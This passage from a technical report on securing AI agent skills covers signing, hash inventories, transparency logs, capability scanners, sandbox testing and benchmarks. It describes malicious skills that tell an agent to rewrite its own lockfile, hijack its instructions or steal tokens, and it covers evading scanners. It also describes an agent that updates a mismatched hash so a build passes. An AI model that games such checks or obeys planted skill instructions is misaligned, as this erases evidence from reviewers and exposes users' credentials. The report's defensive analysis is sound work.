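The publisher may also sign something harmful, deliberately or by mistake. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) compares trusting a signed skill with assuming that a signed program cannot be malware. A signature shows that the signer approved the skill but doesn't prove that they wrote it, because anyone can replace a skill's signature with one made using their own key and present the files as their own.

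An unknown publisher with a valid signature is still unknown, because anyone can create a key in a second. The invented firm's policy could handle the possible results like this:

| Result of the check | Action |
| - | - |
| Valid signature from a listed publisher | Continue to the content review |
| Valid signature from an unknown publisher | Treat the skill as unsigned |
| No signature | Hold for review, or block if earlier versions had one |
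| Invalid signature | Block and investigate |

The rule about earlier versions stops an attacker from bypassing the check by deleting the signature file. It only works if the inventory records which skills normally have signatures. Old versions need a rule too, because their signatures stay valid. Metere proposes a signed version number that can only go up, so that a program rejects an old version once it has encountered a newer one. A new laptop has no record of past versions, so it has to get the latest number from the firm's server.

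### When an agent can edit both the skill and the record

An agent usually has the developer's permissions, so it can write to the skill folders and the lockfile. A malicious skill can therefore instruct the agent to change `deploy.sh` and write the new hash F′ into the lockfile, and the next check will find a match.

This can happen without an attacker. A developer might ask an agent to fix a failing build, and the agent might find a mismatched hash and update the lockfile. The build then passes, but the update has removed the evidence of an unreviewed change.

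Five remedies make this harder, and they rest on different assumptions.

| Remedy | What it adds | What it assumes |
| - | - | - |
| Write permissions | The agent cannot change the skills or the record | The agent cannot get administrator rights |
| A copy on another system | An attacker on the laptop cannot change the stored values | The laptop reported correctly, and its credentials cannot edit old reports |
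| Signed snapshots | Later edits become visible | The agent cannot use the signing key |
| Append-only log | Deleted or changed entries become visible | Someone keeps earlier values of the log and compares them |
| Hardware-backed attestation | Evidence of which software the machine started | The chip is sound, and the software did not change after the measurement |

Restricting write permissions is the first step because it prevents unauthorized edits. The administrator's account that owns the skill folders should also own the record. Metere goes further and fixes the set of skills for a whole session. If the agent tries to change a loaded skill, a person must decide whether to allow it, and the log keeps the hashes from before and after the change. The design assumes the attacker has not taken over the program that runs the agent, the signing key or the log's storage.

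To keep a copy of the record on another system, each laptop sends its reports to a server where it can add entries but not change them. The server should get the approved hashes from the reviewers, not from the laptops. A compromised scanner can still report F while the disk contains F′, and the server will store the false report.

A signed snapshot contains the whole inventory at a given time. The service that signs it should run separately from the agents, because an agent that can request signatures could get a false snapshot signed. Each snapshot needs a sequence number and the hash of the one before it, so that an attacker can't pass off last month's snapshot as today's.

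The same linking works for single log entries. If each entry contains the hash of the previous one, changing an old entry breaks the link after it. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes, so another system has to keep the latest hash.

*NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agent runs, traces this kind of logging back to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps. It also cites Schneier and Kelsey, whose method protects entries made before a break-in. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old key. An attacker who takes over at three o'clock gets the current key but cannot compute the key from two o'clock. A trusted system has to hold the first key to check the entries, and the machine must actually have erased the old keys.

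Hardware-backed attestation guards against false reports from the laptop. As the laptop starts, a security chip records hashes of the software that loads. The server later sends a random number, and the chip signs it and the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the laptop from replaying an old answer. The server compares the hashes with those of approved software, which can include the scanner.

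An attestation of an agent's program does not by itself cover the agent's skills. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that the program stays the same when the agent gains a new tool, so the attestation stays valid. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's full list of skills into its certificate. Before the agent gets access to a protected service, a verifier hashes the current list and refuses access if the two hashes differ.

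In Zhou's tests, the basic version of the check took about 97 microseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Getting an accurate list of current skills is harder, because the verifier takes that list as an input, and if the agent supplies it, a compromised agent can leave out its newest skill. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the check would miss a change to the hidden code.

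### How a Merkle tree makes a log checkable

Checking an old entry in a simple hash chain means working through every entry after it. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, which makes the check much shorter. Many transparency logs, which are public or shared logs that outsiders can check, use Merkle trees.

Suppose the invented firm's log has four entries, each recording that a certain laptop has a skill with a certain hash. Let h₁ to h₄ be the hashes of the entries. The log computes

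h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The log's operator signs and publishes R, the root of the tree. If anyone changes entry 3, then h₃, h₃₄ and R all change.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends h₄ and h₁₂. An auditor who has the entry computes h₃ from it, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, and then combines h₁₂ with h₃₄. If the result equals the signed R, the entry is in the log. The auditor doesn't need to see entries 1, 2 or 4, which may describe laptops outside the audit.

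Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The proof therefore contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the entries would take about 33.6 million bytes. If the log doubles, the proof grows by only 32 bytes.

An auditor can also use the tree to check that the firm has only added entries to the log. Suppose the firm adds entries 5 and 6, with h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆). The new root is H(R, h₅₆). An auditor who kept the old root, R, needs only h₅₆ to check the new one. Since R goes into the calculation unchanged, the first four entries must be the same as before.

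A dishonest operator could still keep two logs that both pass these checks, and show one to the firm and the other to an auditor. To detect this, the log's users have to compare the signed roots they received or rely on independent witnesses who do so.

The programming language Go has a log of this kind for its packages, so a user's software can detect that someone has changed a published version. *skills registry threat models* found that skills rarely had anything comparable. OWASP recommends that registries keep transparency logs covering every publication, update and deletion. But its sample client only downloads a list of hashes from a server and looks for the expected one. It doesn't check a root or a proof, so whoever controls the server can add any hash to the list.

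### Why a log can still be incomplete

A Merkle tree protects only the entries submitted to it. Suppose laptop-117 has twelve skills, but its scanner reports eleven. The firm can get a valid proof for each of the eleven, but nothing in the tree indicates that the twelfth is missing.

The firm can look for missing entries by comparing the log with an independent scan of the disk. It can also have the agent load only skills listed in the log. Some web browsers apply a similar rule and reject a website's certificate unless there is evidence that it is in a public log. An unlisted skill might then remain on the disk, but the agent could not load it in the usual way. However, an agent that can open ordinary files can still read an unlisted `SKILL.md` and follow it.

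### Signed statements of what a skill may do

A publisher can sign a statement about what the skill needs as well as the files themselves. Metere calls this a manifest and requires five fields. A manifest for the firm's deployment skill could look like this, with invented values and simplified labels:

```yaml
label: internal use
capabilities:
  - fs.read(./site)
  - net.egress(the hosting company's domain)
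  - tool.invoke(publish)
signer: key of the web platform team
version: 7
verification: declared
```

The skill is allowed to read the website's files, contact the hosting company and call its `publish` tool. The signature covers both the manifest and the skill's content, so nobody can move the manifest to another skill. Before loading the skill, the agent's software checks that the signer is on its list of signers, that the signature is valid, and that this signer may approve skills with this label and level of verification. If any check fails, the skill does not load. Once the skill is loaded, the software refuses any action that the manifest does not list.

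*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work together, binds each signed manifest to one agent's identity, so another agent cannot copy the manifest and present it as its own. The signature shows only that an issuer vouched for an ability, and the issuer can be wrong. The paper therefore goes too far when it claims that this binding prevents agents from advertising abilities they do not have. The protocol also does not reveal abilities that an agent has but does not advertise.

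Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, argues that signed manifests are useful even when they are false. If an attacker declares that a skill only reads files when it also sends them elsewhere, the signed declaration becomes evidence against the signer. Without it, investigators would have a harmful script and perhaps no record of what its publisher had promised.

The argument holds only if the firm can trace the key to a person or company it can find, and if nobody has stolen the key. A publisher can also avoid a false statement by declaring very broad access, such as permission to run any command. Metere accepts such declarations because they are easy for a reviewer to notice, but a reviewer who sees them every day may stop objecting. A false declaration may also be an honest mistake. In Metere's worked example, a script that summarises web pages saves them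 to a temporary folder, but this access was missing from its manifest.

To use a manifest as evidence, the firm has to keep its own copy of the manifest, the signature and the exact files they cover. If the only copy is in the skill folder, a malicious skill can delete it along with its script.

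## Checking that a skill does what its record says

A signed manifest preserves a publisher's claims about a skill, but someone still has to compare those claims with the skill's code and instructions. Most authors declare very little. Xiong and Zhang searched 64,324 ClawHub skills for twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. They found 153,986 matches, counting each kind of action once per skill. Only 450 came from a header field that declared the action, and the rest came from text patterns elsewhere in the skill. For most skills, a checker therefore has to infer the claims from ordinary prose, as well as determine what the skill actually does.

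### Comparing declared and actual capabilities

In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) reduce this check to a comparison of two sets. They work at Palo Alto Networks, which sells a skill scanner. Their method, BIV, describes every skill using the same 29 capabilities.

| Category | Capabilities |
| - | - |
| Network (4) | Sending web requests, opening other outgoing connections, accepting incoming ones, downloading and running a program |
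| Files (7) | Reading project files, sensitive files or the home folder; writing ordinary or sensitive files; listing files; deleting files |
| Processes (4) | Running programs, running shell commands, evaluating code, evaluating code built at run time |
| Environment (3) | Reading particular environment variables, sensitive ones, or all of them |
| Encoding (3) | Base64, encryption, compression |
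| Credentials (3) | Reading, creating or sending them |
| Instructions (5) | Overriding the agent's instructions, hiding actions from the user, changing the agent's identity, acting silently, telling the agent to send data out |

Let D be the set of capabilities that a skill's metadata declares, and A the set that its code and instructions use. The undeclared capabilities are A − D, and the unused ones are D − A. Wu and colleagues count every capability in either set as a deviation.

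Suppose a skill called `weekly-report` is described as reading the project's files and writing a summary file. Its script reads the files but never writes a file. It also reads an access token from an environment variable (a named value that the system passes to programs) and sends text to a web address.

D = { read project files, write files }

A = { read project files, read a sensitive environment variable, send web requests }

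A − D = { read a sensitive environment variable, send web requests }

D − A = { write files }

The undeclared behavior is more urgent, because a user who approved the skill based on its description had no reason to expect it to read a token or contact a website. The unused declaration does no harm today, but if the firm grants permissions from the declared list, the skill gets write access that a later version could abuse.

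The two sets don't show whether `weekly-report` steals anything. The token might belong to a service that formats the summary, which the skill's author forgot to mention, or the script might send the token to a stranger. D and A are the same in both cases. BIV also records how data moves through a skill, for example from an environment variable through base64 encoding to a web request, but it doesn't record the address. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a call to the skill's own service therefore looks like a call to any other host.

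For the same reason, a skill can steal files without any deviation. If it declares that it reads project files and sends web requests, it can send those files to an attacker and A will still equal D. An empty difference means only that the metadata mentions every capability the method found.

*Trust No Skill*, a summary from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, gives two rules for judging a skill by comparing the capabilities it declares with those it uses. A skill passes if it declares every capability it uses, and it fails if it declares a permission it never uses. A skill that declares two capabilities and uses only one of them would both pass and fail. An inventory can avoid this problem by listing the capabilities a skill uses without declaring separately from those it declares without using.

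### Where the two sets come from

BIV sorts a skill's text by function rather than by file. Descriptive header fields count as metadata, but a header line instructing the agent to always use the skill counts as an instruction. This matters because skill authors can put commands in the header. Wu and colleagues describe a skill presented as a messaging integration whose metadata contained commands to use it for every question and to route each conversation through a background script.

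To find D, an ordinary program reads the structured fields in the header and in any files that describe tools or interfaces, and a language model reads the prose descriptions. D contains everything that either of them finds.

The method finds A with a different program for each programming language. For Python, the program builds a tree of the code's structure and follows data from one function to another. For JavaScript and shell scripts, it searches for text patterns and connects a data source to a destination only when both are in the same file. If one JavaScript file reads a password and another sends it, the program can list both capabilities but cannot connect them. A language model then checks the written instructions for further capabilities and for attempts to take control of the agent.

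The language model can invent capabilities, so its answers go through three filters. The first rejects an answer that just copies the list of categories. The second requires a quotation from the skill for each capability. It removed 5.7% of the model's claims, including some that were probably true but misquoted the skill. The third checks that words related to a high-risk capability appear near the quotation.

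BIV gives a file and line number for a capability it finds in code and a quotation for one it finds in instructions, so a reviewer can check the source. For 13.9% of the capability deviations, BIV inferred the capability from a combination of other evidence, so there is no particular passage to cite. Its output marks these cases, and an inventory that imports the results should keep the marks.

### What the registry study found

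Wu and colleagues applied BIV, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model, to 49,943 skills they downloaded from OpenClaw's registry in early 2026. They found 250,706 deviations. In 135,187 of these, the skill used a capability it had not declared, and in the rest it declared a capability it did not use.

The researchers found at least one deviation in 80.0% of the skills, or 91.0% by another count given in a footnote. For the lower figure, they counted skills with the same name as one, grouped similar deviations with a clustering program, and left out deviations that fitted no group. For the higher figure, they counted every skill separately and included every deviation.

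Both figures suggest that skill descriptions are a poor source for an inventory's capability fields. They don't show that most skills are deceptive, because the standard doesn't require authors to list capabilities. A weather skill whose description never mentions web requests would count as having an undeclared capability.

The researchers then classified 163,754 of the deviations by their likely cause. They attributed 81.1% to developers' oversights and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The first group includes 8,004 ambiguous cases, and without them the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

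These labels are a classifier's predictions. Fifteen fixed rules labelled 45.9% of the cases, and a language model labelled the rest, considering all of a skill's deviations together. Some of the results follow partly from the rules. The first rule labels any capability in the "instructions" category as an attempt to hijack the agent, so it is unsurprising that 96% of the undeclared capabilities in that category were labelled adversarial. Another rule labels access to credentials combined with outgoing network requests as credential theft, although a legitimate program that logs in to an online service needs both. Conversely, another rule labels unused declarations as harmless.

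The study also predicts multi-step attack chains in 2,490 of the skills (5.0%). The classifier looked for ten predefined combinations, and the most common, stealing a secret and sending it out, appeared in 1,587 skills. Nobody ran these skills to confirm an attack. Bhardwaj cites a scan of 98,380 skills from several platforms that confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. The true rate could lie between these figures, because the two studies cover different skills and a scan that counts only confirmed cases will miss some. Still, the gap is a good reason to treat the 2,490 as candidates for review.

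Wu and colleagues tested the reliability of the capability claims but not of the intent labels. Two people, one of them a co-author, examined 150 deviations without seeing the classifier's output. Both reached a clear answer on 122, and the recorded evidence supported between 87.7% and 97.5% of those. In a separate check with language models, the two models that BIV does not use upheld only 61.1% of the claims they examined, and their verdicts often differed. That check also suggested that BIV finds only 65 to 70% of the capabilities it should.

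### How well BIV detects malicious skills

The researchers also used BIV's output to detect malicious skills. A language model receives the skill, along with the capabilities and data flows that BIV found, and classifies the skill as malicious or safe. A fixed rule can override a "safe" classification if the evidence is serious enough.

In one case, a skill for editing presentations declared only file access, but one line in a 38-kilobyte script opened a connection that let an outside machine control the computer. The language model classified the skill as safe, but the fixed rule overrode that classification.

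On a test set of 906 skills, 404 of them malicious, this detector had an F1 score of 0.949. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious skills that the detector flags. A language model that read the same skills without BIV's evidence scored 0.812.

However, only 44 of the 404 malicious skills came from real attacks. The researchers generated the other 360 using published attack methods. The detector found 28 of the 44, while the language model alone found 14. The detector's F1 score on these 44 and 410 harmless skills was 0.68. BIV's evidence therefore seems to help, but the real sample is small. Recall on the real attacks also varied with the language model, from 55% with Gemini 3 Pro to 86% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

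The value of a warning also depends on how rare malicious skills are. Suppose a firm checks 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. If the detector finds 64% of those, as it did with the real samples, it flags 64. Its false-positive rate across the whole test was 2.2%, so it would also flag about 218 of the 9,900 harmless skills. Only 64 of the 282 flagged skills, or 23%, would be malicious, and the detector would miss the other 36 malicious skills.

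The method reads skills without running them, so it can miss code that a script assembles or downloads later. It also cannot record capabilities outside the 29 it covers. Unit 42 warns that the method is not robust against an attacker who has read the paper. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports more generally that attackers can disguise harmful skills to get them past scanners.

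### SkillFortify's guarantee and its assumptions

Bhardwaj's SkillFortify aims to guarantee mathematically that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. It distinguishes eight resources: files, the network, environment variables, the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. For each resource, a skill can have one of four levels of access (NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN).

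The program searches a skill for operations and infers the lowest access level that allows each one. A web address requires at least READ access to the network, and a request that sends data requires WRITE. A shell command requires WRITE access to the shell. The program takes the highest level it infers for each resource and compares it with the declared level.

If `weekly-report` declared its access in this form, the result would be:

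| Resource | Declared | Inferred | Violation |
| - | - | - | - |
| Files | WRITE | READ | No |
| Environment variables | NONE | READ | Yes |
| Network | NONE | WRITE | Yes |

Unlike BIV, this check doesn't report the unused permission to write files, because READ is below WRITE.

SkillFortify's central theorem is that if the analysis reports no violations, no run of the skill exceeds the declared access. Logicians call such an analysis sound. The proof joins two inequalities for each resource:

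access during a run ≤ inferred access ≤ declared access

The program checks the second inequality directly. The first is an assumption about how well the program understands the skill, and it holds only under several conditions:

- The program must extract every relevant operation. It misses a command that a script puts together while running, or a web address that the script reads from another file.
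- Its rules must assign each operation to every resource it affects. Going by the published rules, `scp`, a command that copies files between computers, would count as shell access but not as network access, because it needs no web address.
- The model must not do anything that the extracted operations leave out. The analysis covers commands and code, but the same written instructions can lead different models to different actions.

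The guarantee also depends on what the skill declares. A skill that declares ADMIN access to all eight resources can never violate its declaration. Bhardwaj therefore presents the theorem as a result about staying within declared access, not about detecting malware. The paper also describes a design for a sandbox that would enforce the declared levels while a skill runs, but leaves it to future work.

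Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless generated skills. It flagged 250 of the malicious skills and none of the harmless ones, for an F1 score of 96.15%. The 20 it missed included all eight that used a name from a company's private collection and four of the eight whose names imitated popular skills. To recognise such tricks, a program needs a list of the genuine names as well as the skill itself.

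The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of how SkillFortify would perform on real skills. Bhardwaj generated the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious, while real ones often run programs and contact websites. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real installations would be a harder test, and that the theorem doesn't explain the result. A sound analysis should tend to produce more false alarms, because it assumes the highest access an operation might need. The study also didn't run other scanners on the same skills, so it can't show that SkillFortify is better than they are.

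SkillFortify has a rule that looks for encoded data together with a connection to an outside address, which can indicate theft. In one experiment, the rule fired 44 times, always on a skill that simple text patterns had already caught, so removing it would have left the number of detected skills at 250. Bhardwaj had expected this information-flow analysis to find skills that the patterns missed.

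Bhardwaj leaves open whether the technique or the test set is responsible, since every generated skill with that combination also contained a recognisable pattern. BIV's better results don't answer this question, because its detector combined data flows with other evidence and the researchers did not test the flows separately.

### How often ClawHub's scanners agree

Xiong and Zhang examined the three scanners that ClawHub uses. One uses a language model, another analyses the files without running them (static analysis), and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus programs. In June 2026, 61,990 skills had a usable result from all three.

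The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these skills, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874 of them. A flag usually meant "suspicious". The language-model scanner used that label 22,862 times and "malicious" once.

Disagreement among the scanners doesn't show which is right, so the researchers had two reviewers with experience in software security label a sample of 180 skills. Both labelled every skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their differences. They decided that 69 of the skills needed human review. To count, a skill had to raise a specific concern, such as privacy or financial risk, and not just be able to do something sensitive.

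| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity |
| - | - | - | - |
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of the skills flagged by human reviewers that the scanner also flagged. Specificity is the share of the remaining skills that the scanner passed. Static analysis raised few false alarms but missed almost four-fifths of the skills that the reviewers flagged. Agreement between scanners was not reliable either, since the reviewers would have flagged an estimated 24% of the skills that all three scanners passed.

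These rates apply to a small and unusual part of ClawHub. The researchers needed an exact copy of each skill's latest version to be sure that the reviewers and the scanners had judged the same files. Their file archive ended on 20 March 2026, so a skill qualified only if it existed by then, had not changed by June and matched the archive in every file. Only 276 of the 61,990 skills qualified. The researchers drew their 180 cases from these, taking 80 of the 122 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 of the 154 that none had. They then weighted the results to represent all 276.

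Newer and frequently updated skills are therefore missing, and the scanners may do better or worse on them. The reviewers also flagged skills for a wider range of concerns than malware, so the rates don't measure malware detection, and a sensitivity of 21.67% doesn't mean that static analysis misses 78% of malicious skills.

The study still gives a good reason not to copy a registry's "clean" badge into an inventory as a fact. Xiong and Zhang conclude that neither a single scanner's result nor a majority vote can be treated as the truth. An inventory should keep each scanner's result separately, including "unknown" where a scanner could not read the skill.

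### Why a skill can do more on one machine than another

A skill's effective authority is what it can do on a given host under that host's permissions and sandbox. P is the set of capabilities that the host permits. If A is complete, the skill's effective authority is the overlap of A and P.

`weekly-report` can have the same folder hash on three machines and still behave differently on each. On a laptop with no restrictions, it can read the token and send it out. In a sandbox that blocks the network, it can read the token, but the web request fails. In a sandbox without the environment variable, there is no token to read.

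The analysis that produced A may have missed something, so a cautious estimate of the possible damage should start from P. If a host reliably blocks network access, hidden code can't make network requests either.

The header's `allowed-tools` field lists pre-approved tools, but the agent can still use unlisted ones under the host's ordinary permission rules. Willison (2025) quotes an example from the standard, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, which pre-approves file reading and two kinds of command, `git` and `jq`. Microsoft marks the field as experimental in its documentation and warns that support varies between agents.

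The field has a different effect in some hosts. Docker Agent, for example, uses it to restrict skills that run as a separate sub-agent.

| Host | Effect of listing only `Read` |
| - | - |
| Claude Code | The skill can read files without asking, and other tools follow the usual rules |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | None, because it ignores the field |
| Docker Agent, skill in a sub-agent | The sub-agent keeps only those of the main agent's tools whose names match the list |

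The same line can therefore expand what a skill is allowed to do in one product and restrict it in another. Tool names also differ between products, so `Read` might match nothing in an agent that uses another name for the same tool.

A skill's behavior can also depend on where the agent loads it from. According to Docker, Docker Agent doesn't run commands embedded in the `SKILL.md` of a skill it fetches from GitHub, and it ignores that skill's requests for a different model or additional sets of tools. These limits may no longer apply if a developer copies the skill's folder to the laptop and installs it as a local skill.

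Li and colleagues trace much of this uncertainty to the standard, which includes no enforcement of the capabilities a skill declares. Even if a host puts the skill in a sandbox, an auditor can't tell whether the limits suit the skill, because its author never had to state what it needs. The inventory should therefore record the effective authority of each installation, with the product, its version, the permission and sandbox settings, and the time. A single "permissions" field copied from the skill's header would be wrong on some machines.

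### Watching a skill run

Running a skill in a sandbox can reveal actions that reading its files does not. Help Net Security describes SkillDetonate, a tool that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built for this purpose. An agent uses the skill in a closed environment while the tool records requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. The tool also marks sensitive data when the skill reads it and tracks that data through files, programs, network requests and the agent's context. If `weekly-report` sent its token to an unexpected address, the record could show both the token and the destination, which BIV's comparison leaves out.

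The tool also catches instructions that a skill writes for itself while running, and feeds them back to the agent in the same session. This lets it observe attacks whose later steps are not in the original files. It detected 97% of generated attacks, with a false-positive rate of about 2%, and 87% of real malicious skills.

A sandbox shows only what the agent did in that test. If the agent skips an instruction, the code behind it never runs and doesn't appear in the record. According to Help Net Security, this was the main reason the tool missed real malicious skills. An attacker can also write instructions that steer the agent away from the harmful part during the test. Differences between the test and normal use can also hide harmful behavior. For example, a skill for deploying a website may do nothing suspicious in a sandbox with no website or passwords.

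Each test takes about two and a half minutes, so a hypothetical firm with 300 skill versions would need 12.5 hours on one machine to test each version once. That is manageable before installation, but it shows how each version behaves in only one run, with one agent and one set of requests. Testing more varied requests would cover more of a skill's behaviour and take proportionally longer.

### What to record as fact

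An inventory can record as fact what someone can check directly in the files or settings. It needs to name the method and give a date for any conclusion about what a skill can do or why its author wrote it that way.

| Entry | How to record it |
| - | - |
| The folder had a certain hash at 09:04 | Fact |
| Line 31 of `report.py` contains a web request | Fact about the file, which doesn't show that the line ever runs |
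| The header lists `Read` under `allowed-tools` | Fact about the header, with its effect recorded for each host |
| The laptop's sandbox was off at 09:04 | Fact about that time |
| The skill sent a request to a certain address during a test | Fact about that run |
| The skill uses an undeclared capability | Finding of a named method |
| The skill stays within its declared access | Finding, with the method's assumptions |
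| The author meant to steal data | Prediction, unless an investigation has confirmed it |
| The skill is malicious or harmless | Finding of a scanner or reviewer |

The statement "Scanner X reported no findings on 5 October" will still be true if someone later discovers an attack, but "the skill is safe" may turn out to have been false all along. Bhardwaj quotes a similar warning from the documentation for Cisco's scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk".

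The record for `weekly-report` could store its results like this, with invented values:

```yaml
findings:
  - method: capability comparison with BIV's 29 categories
    tool version: 1.4
    language model: exact model identifier
    date: 5 October 2026
    folder hash: SHA-256, begins 91d3c7e8
    undeclared: read sensitive environment variable, send web requests
    unused: write files
    evidence: scripts/report.py, lines 12 and 31
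    intent: not assessed

  - method: sandbox run
    agent and model: exact versions
    date: 5 October 2026
    folder hash: SHA-256, begins 91d3c7e8
    requests tested: three weekly reports
    observed: token sent to reports.example.com
    not tested: monthly reports
```

The model identifier is necessary because different models can give different answers about the same files. The same model may also give different answers from one run to the next, since Wu and colleagues did not fix the randomness in its output. The firm should therefore keep the original result, including the quotations and line numbers, rather than rely on reproducing it.

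Each finding, like a review, applies only to the folder hash recorded next to it, so a changed skill needs a new analysis. A new scanner version is also a reason to repeat the analysis, even if the skill is the same. If the results differ, the inventory should keep both so that readers can tell whether the skill or the method changed.

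## Using the inventory for approval, evaluation and audit

Approvals, like findings, should be tied to a folder hash. If the invented firm approves `deploy-site` by name, the approval also covers next month's version and any unrelated skill with the same name.

### Approving a hash

The firm first puts a copy of the skill where its author cannot change it and computes the folder hash. A reviewer reads that copy and records a decision, here with invented values:

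```yaml
decision: approved
folder hash: SHA-256, begins a41f09d2
author: web platform team
reviewer: J. Okoro
date: 14 September 2026
allowed on: developer laptops, not the live web server
expires: 14 March 2027
```

Before a laptop installs or loads a skill, a program hashes the skill's folder and checks whether that hash has been approved or rejected. It allows approved skills, blocks rejected ones and sends unknown ones to the reviewers. The "allowed on" line is needed because a skill can do more on some hosts than on others.

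Hashes work less well for rejections, because adding one space to a rejected skill gives it a new hash. The firm should therefore also record the publishers and sources it has rejected.

A stored decision saves work when the same files reappear. Palo Alto Networks' *Troubleshoot AI Skill Security Scans* describes a scanner that may take up to five minutes to scan a new skill but returns a result almost instantly for one with a known fingerprint. Even so, OWASP advises firms to rescan installed skills as scanners improve.

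### Who reviews, and what they look for

Anthropic's rule that authors should not review their own skills makes sense because authors tend to read what they meant to write, and because an attacker who has taken over an author's account could otherwise use it to approve a malicious update.

Anthropic's products follow this rule only in part. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, a reviewer sees every file in a submitted skill, the changes since the published version and any scan result. The author's later edits don't reach anyone until a reviewer approves them. But anyone with permission to review can publish their own skills without a review. A firm can prevent this by giving review permission only to people who don't write skills.

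Human review is also optional. On Enterprise plans with scanning switched on, the default setting publishes a member's skill to the whole organisation once it passes the scan. Members can also share skills directly with colleagues, who then get every new version automatically. A firm that wants a person to read each skill has to select "Requires review" and restrict direct sharing.

Anthropic provides a checklist for the review. The reviewer reads every file, runs the scripts in a sandbox and compares the results with the skill's description. The reviewer also looks for passwords stored in the files and for instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions from the user or behave differently for certain inputs. The checklist also covers ways data can leave, both over the network and through the agent's replies.

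An accompanying table rates several features as a high concern, including scripts, web addresses and references to MCP servers. Many useful skills have at least one of these, so a "high" rating shows a reviewer where to look and is not a reason to reject the skill.

### What Anthropic's scanner covers

Anthropic offers Enterprise customers automatic scanning of skills and plugins. Most scans take one or two minutes and end in a pass, a warning or a failure, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. The scanner does not cover all skills.

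| Skill | Scanned? |
| - | - |
| Someone uploads or edits it in claude.ai or Cowork | Yes |
| It is part of a plugin that someone uploads | Yes, along with the plugin's hooks |
| It was in the organisation before scanning began | No |
| A member created it with Claude | No |
| Someone uploads it through the API | No |
| It comes from a connected MCP server | No |
| A developer copies it into a folder on a laptop | No, because nobody uploads it |

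The scanner also excludes organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use its settings for US health-privacy law.

Scanning is on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. Such an organisation may have both unscanned skills from September and scanned skills from October, so its inventory needs separate values for "passed" and "not scanned".

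Users can still use a skill with a warning once they acknowledge the warning. An administrator can select "Allow anyway" for a blocked skill or one with a warning, which removes the notice for everyone but applies only to that version. The inventory should record who did this and why, since later users will not see that the skill was blocked or had a warning. Anthropic is introducing this option gradually, and still states on its page on managing skills that a blocked skill cannot be approved for the organisation.

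A pass means that the scanner found no sign of deliberate misuse. Anthropic warns that a skill can pass and still cause harm by mistake.

### Whether skills improve an agent's work

A security review doesn't show whether a skill is useful. To find out, a firm can have an agent do the same tasks with and without it.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work. Each task came with skills that explained general methods without giving the answer, and a program checked the results. The study tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, running each task three times with skills and three times without. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them.

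The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the combination. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, another agent program. Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations tested. The loss was only 1.3 points in the earlier results that Jiang and colleagues cite, but *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) cautions against comparing scores across versions of the benchmark because its tasks and skills have changed.

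The average gain probably overstates the effect of a typical skill, because the benchmark excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Thirteen of the remaining tasks had lower pass rates with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, a difference of four runs out of 54, which could be due to chance.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering. It used a model to write ten tasks for each skill, then ran every task with and without the skill in four combinations of model and agent. On average, the share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9% with the skills. Four skills had a statistically significant benefit, two did significant harm, and 92 had no significant effect.

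At this study's 5% threshold, up to about five of 98 skills with no effect would appear to have one by chance, so some of those six results may be luck. The evidence is stronger for `viper-configuration`, which raised the score by 17.7 points on average and helped in all four combinations, because it led agents to use a software library that the tasks required. `asyncio-patterns` lowered the score by 17.0 points, and in the logs, agents followed its templates instead of the task's explicit instructions.

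Han and colleagues also report that 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and harming when the same model ran in a different agent. They take this as evidence that a skill's usefulness depends on the configuration. But one would also expect about this number if most of the skills had no real effect, because their measured effects would switch direction about half the time.

The invented firm cannot learn from either benchmark whether `deploy-site` is worth keeping, so it needs its own tests. Anthropic asks skill authors for three to five sample requests, including some that should not activate the skill, and recommends testing with every model the firm uses. Three to five requests are enough to catch obvious faults but too few to measure reliability. A skill that works only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all five tests (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

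### How other skills change the result

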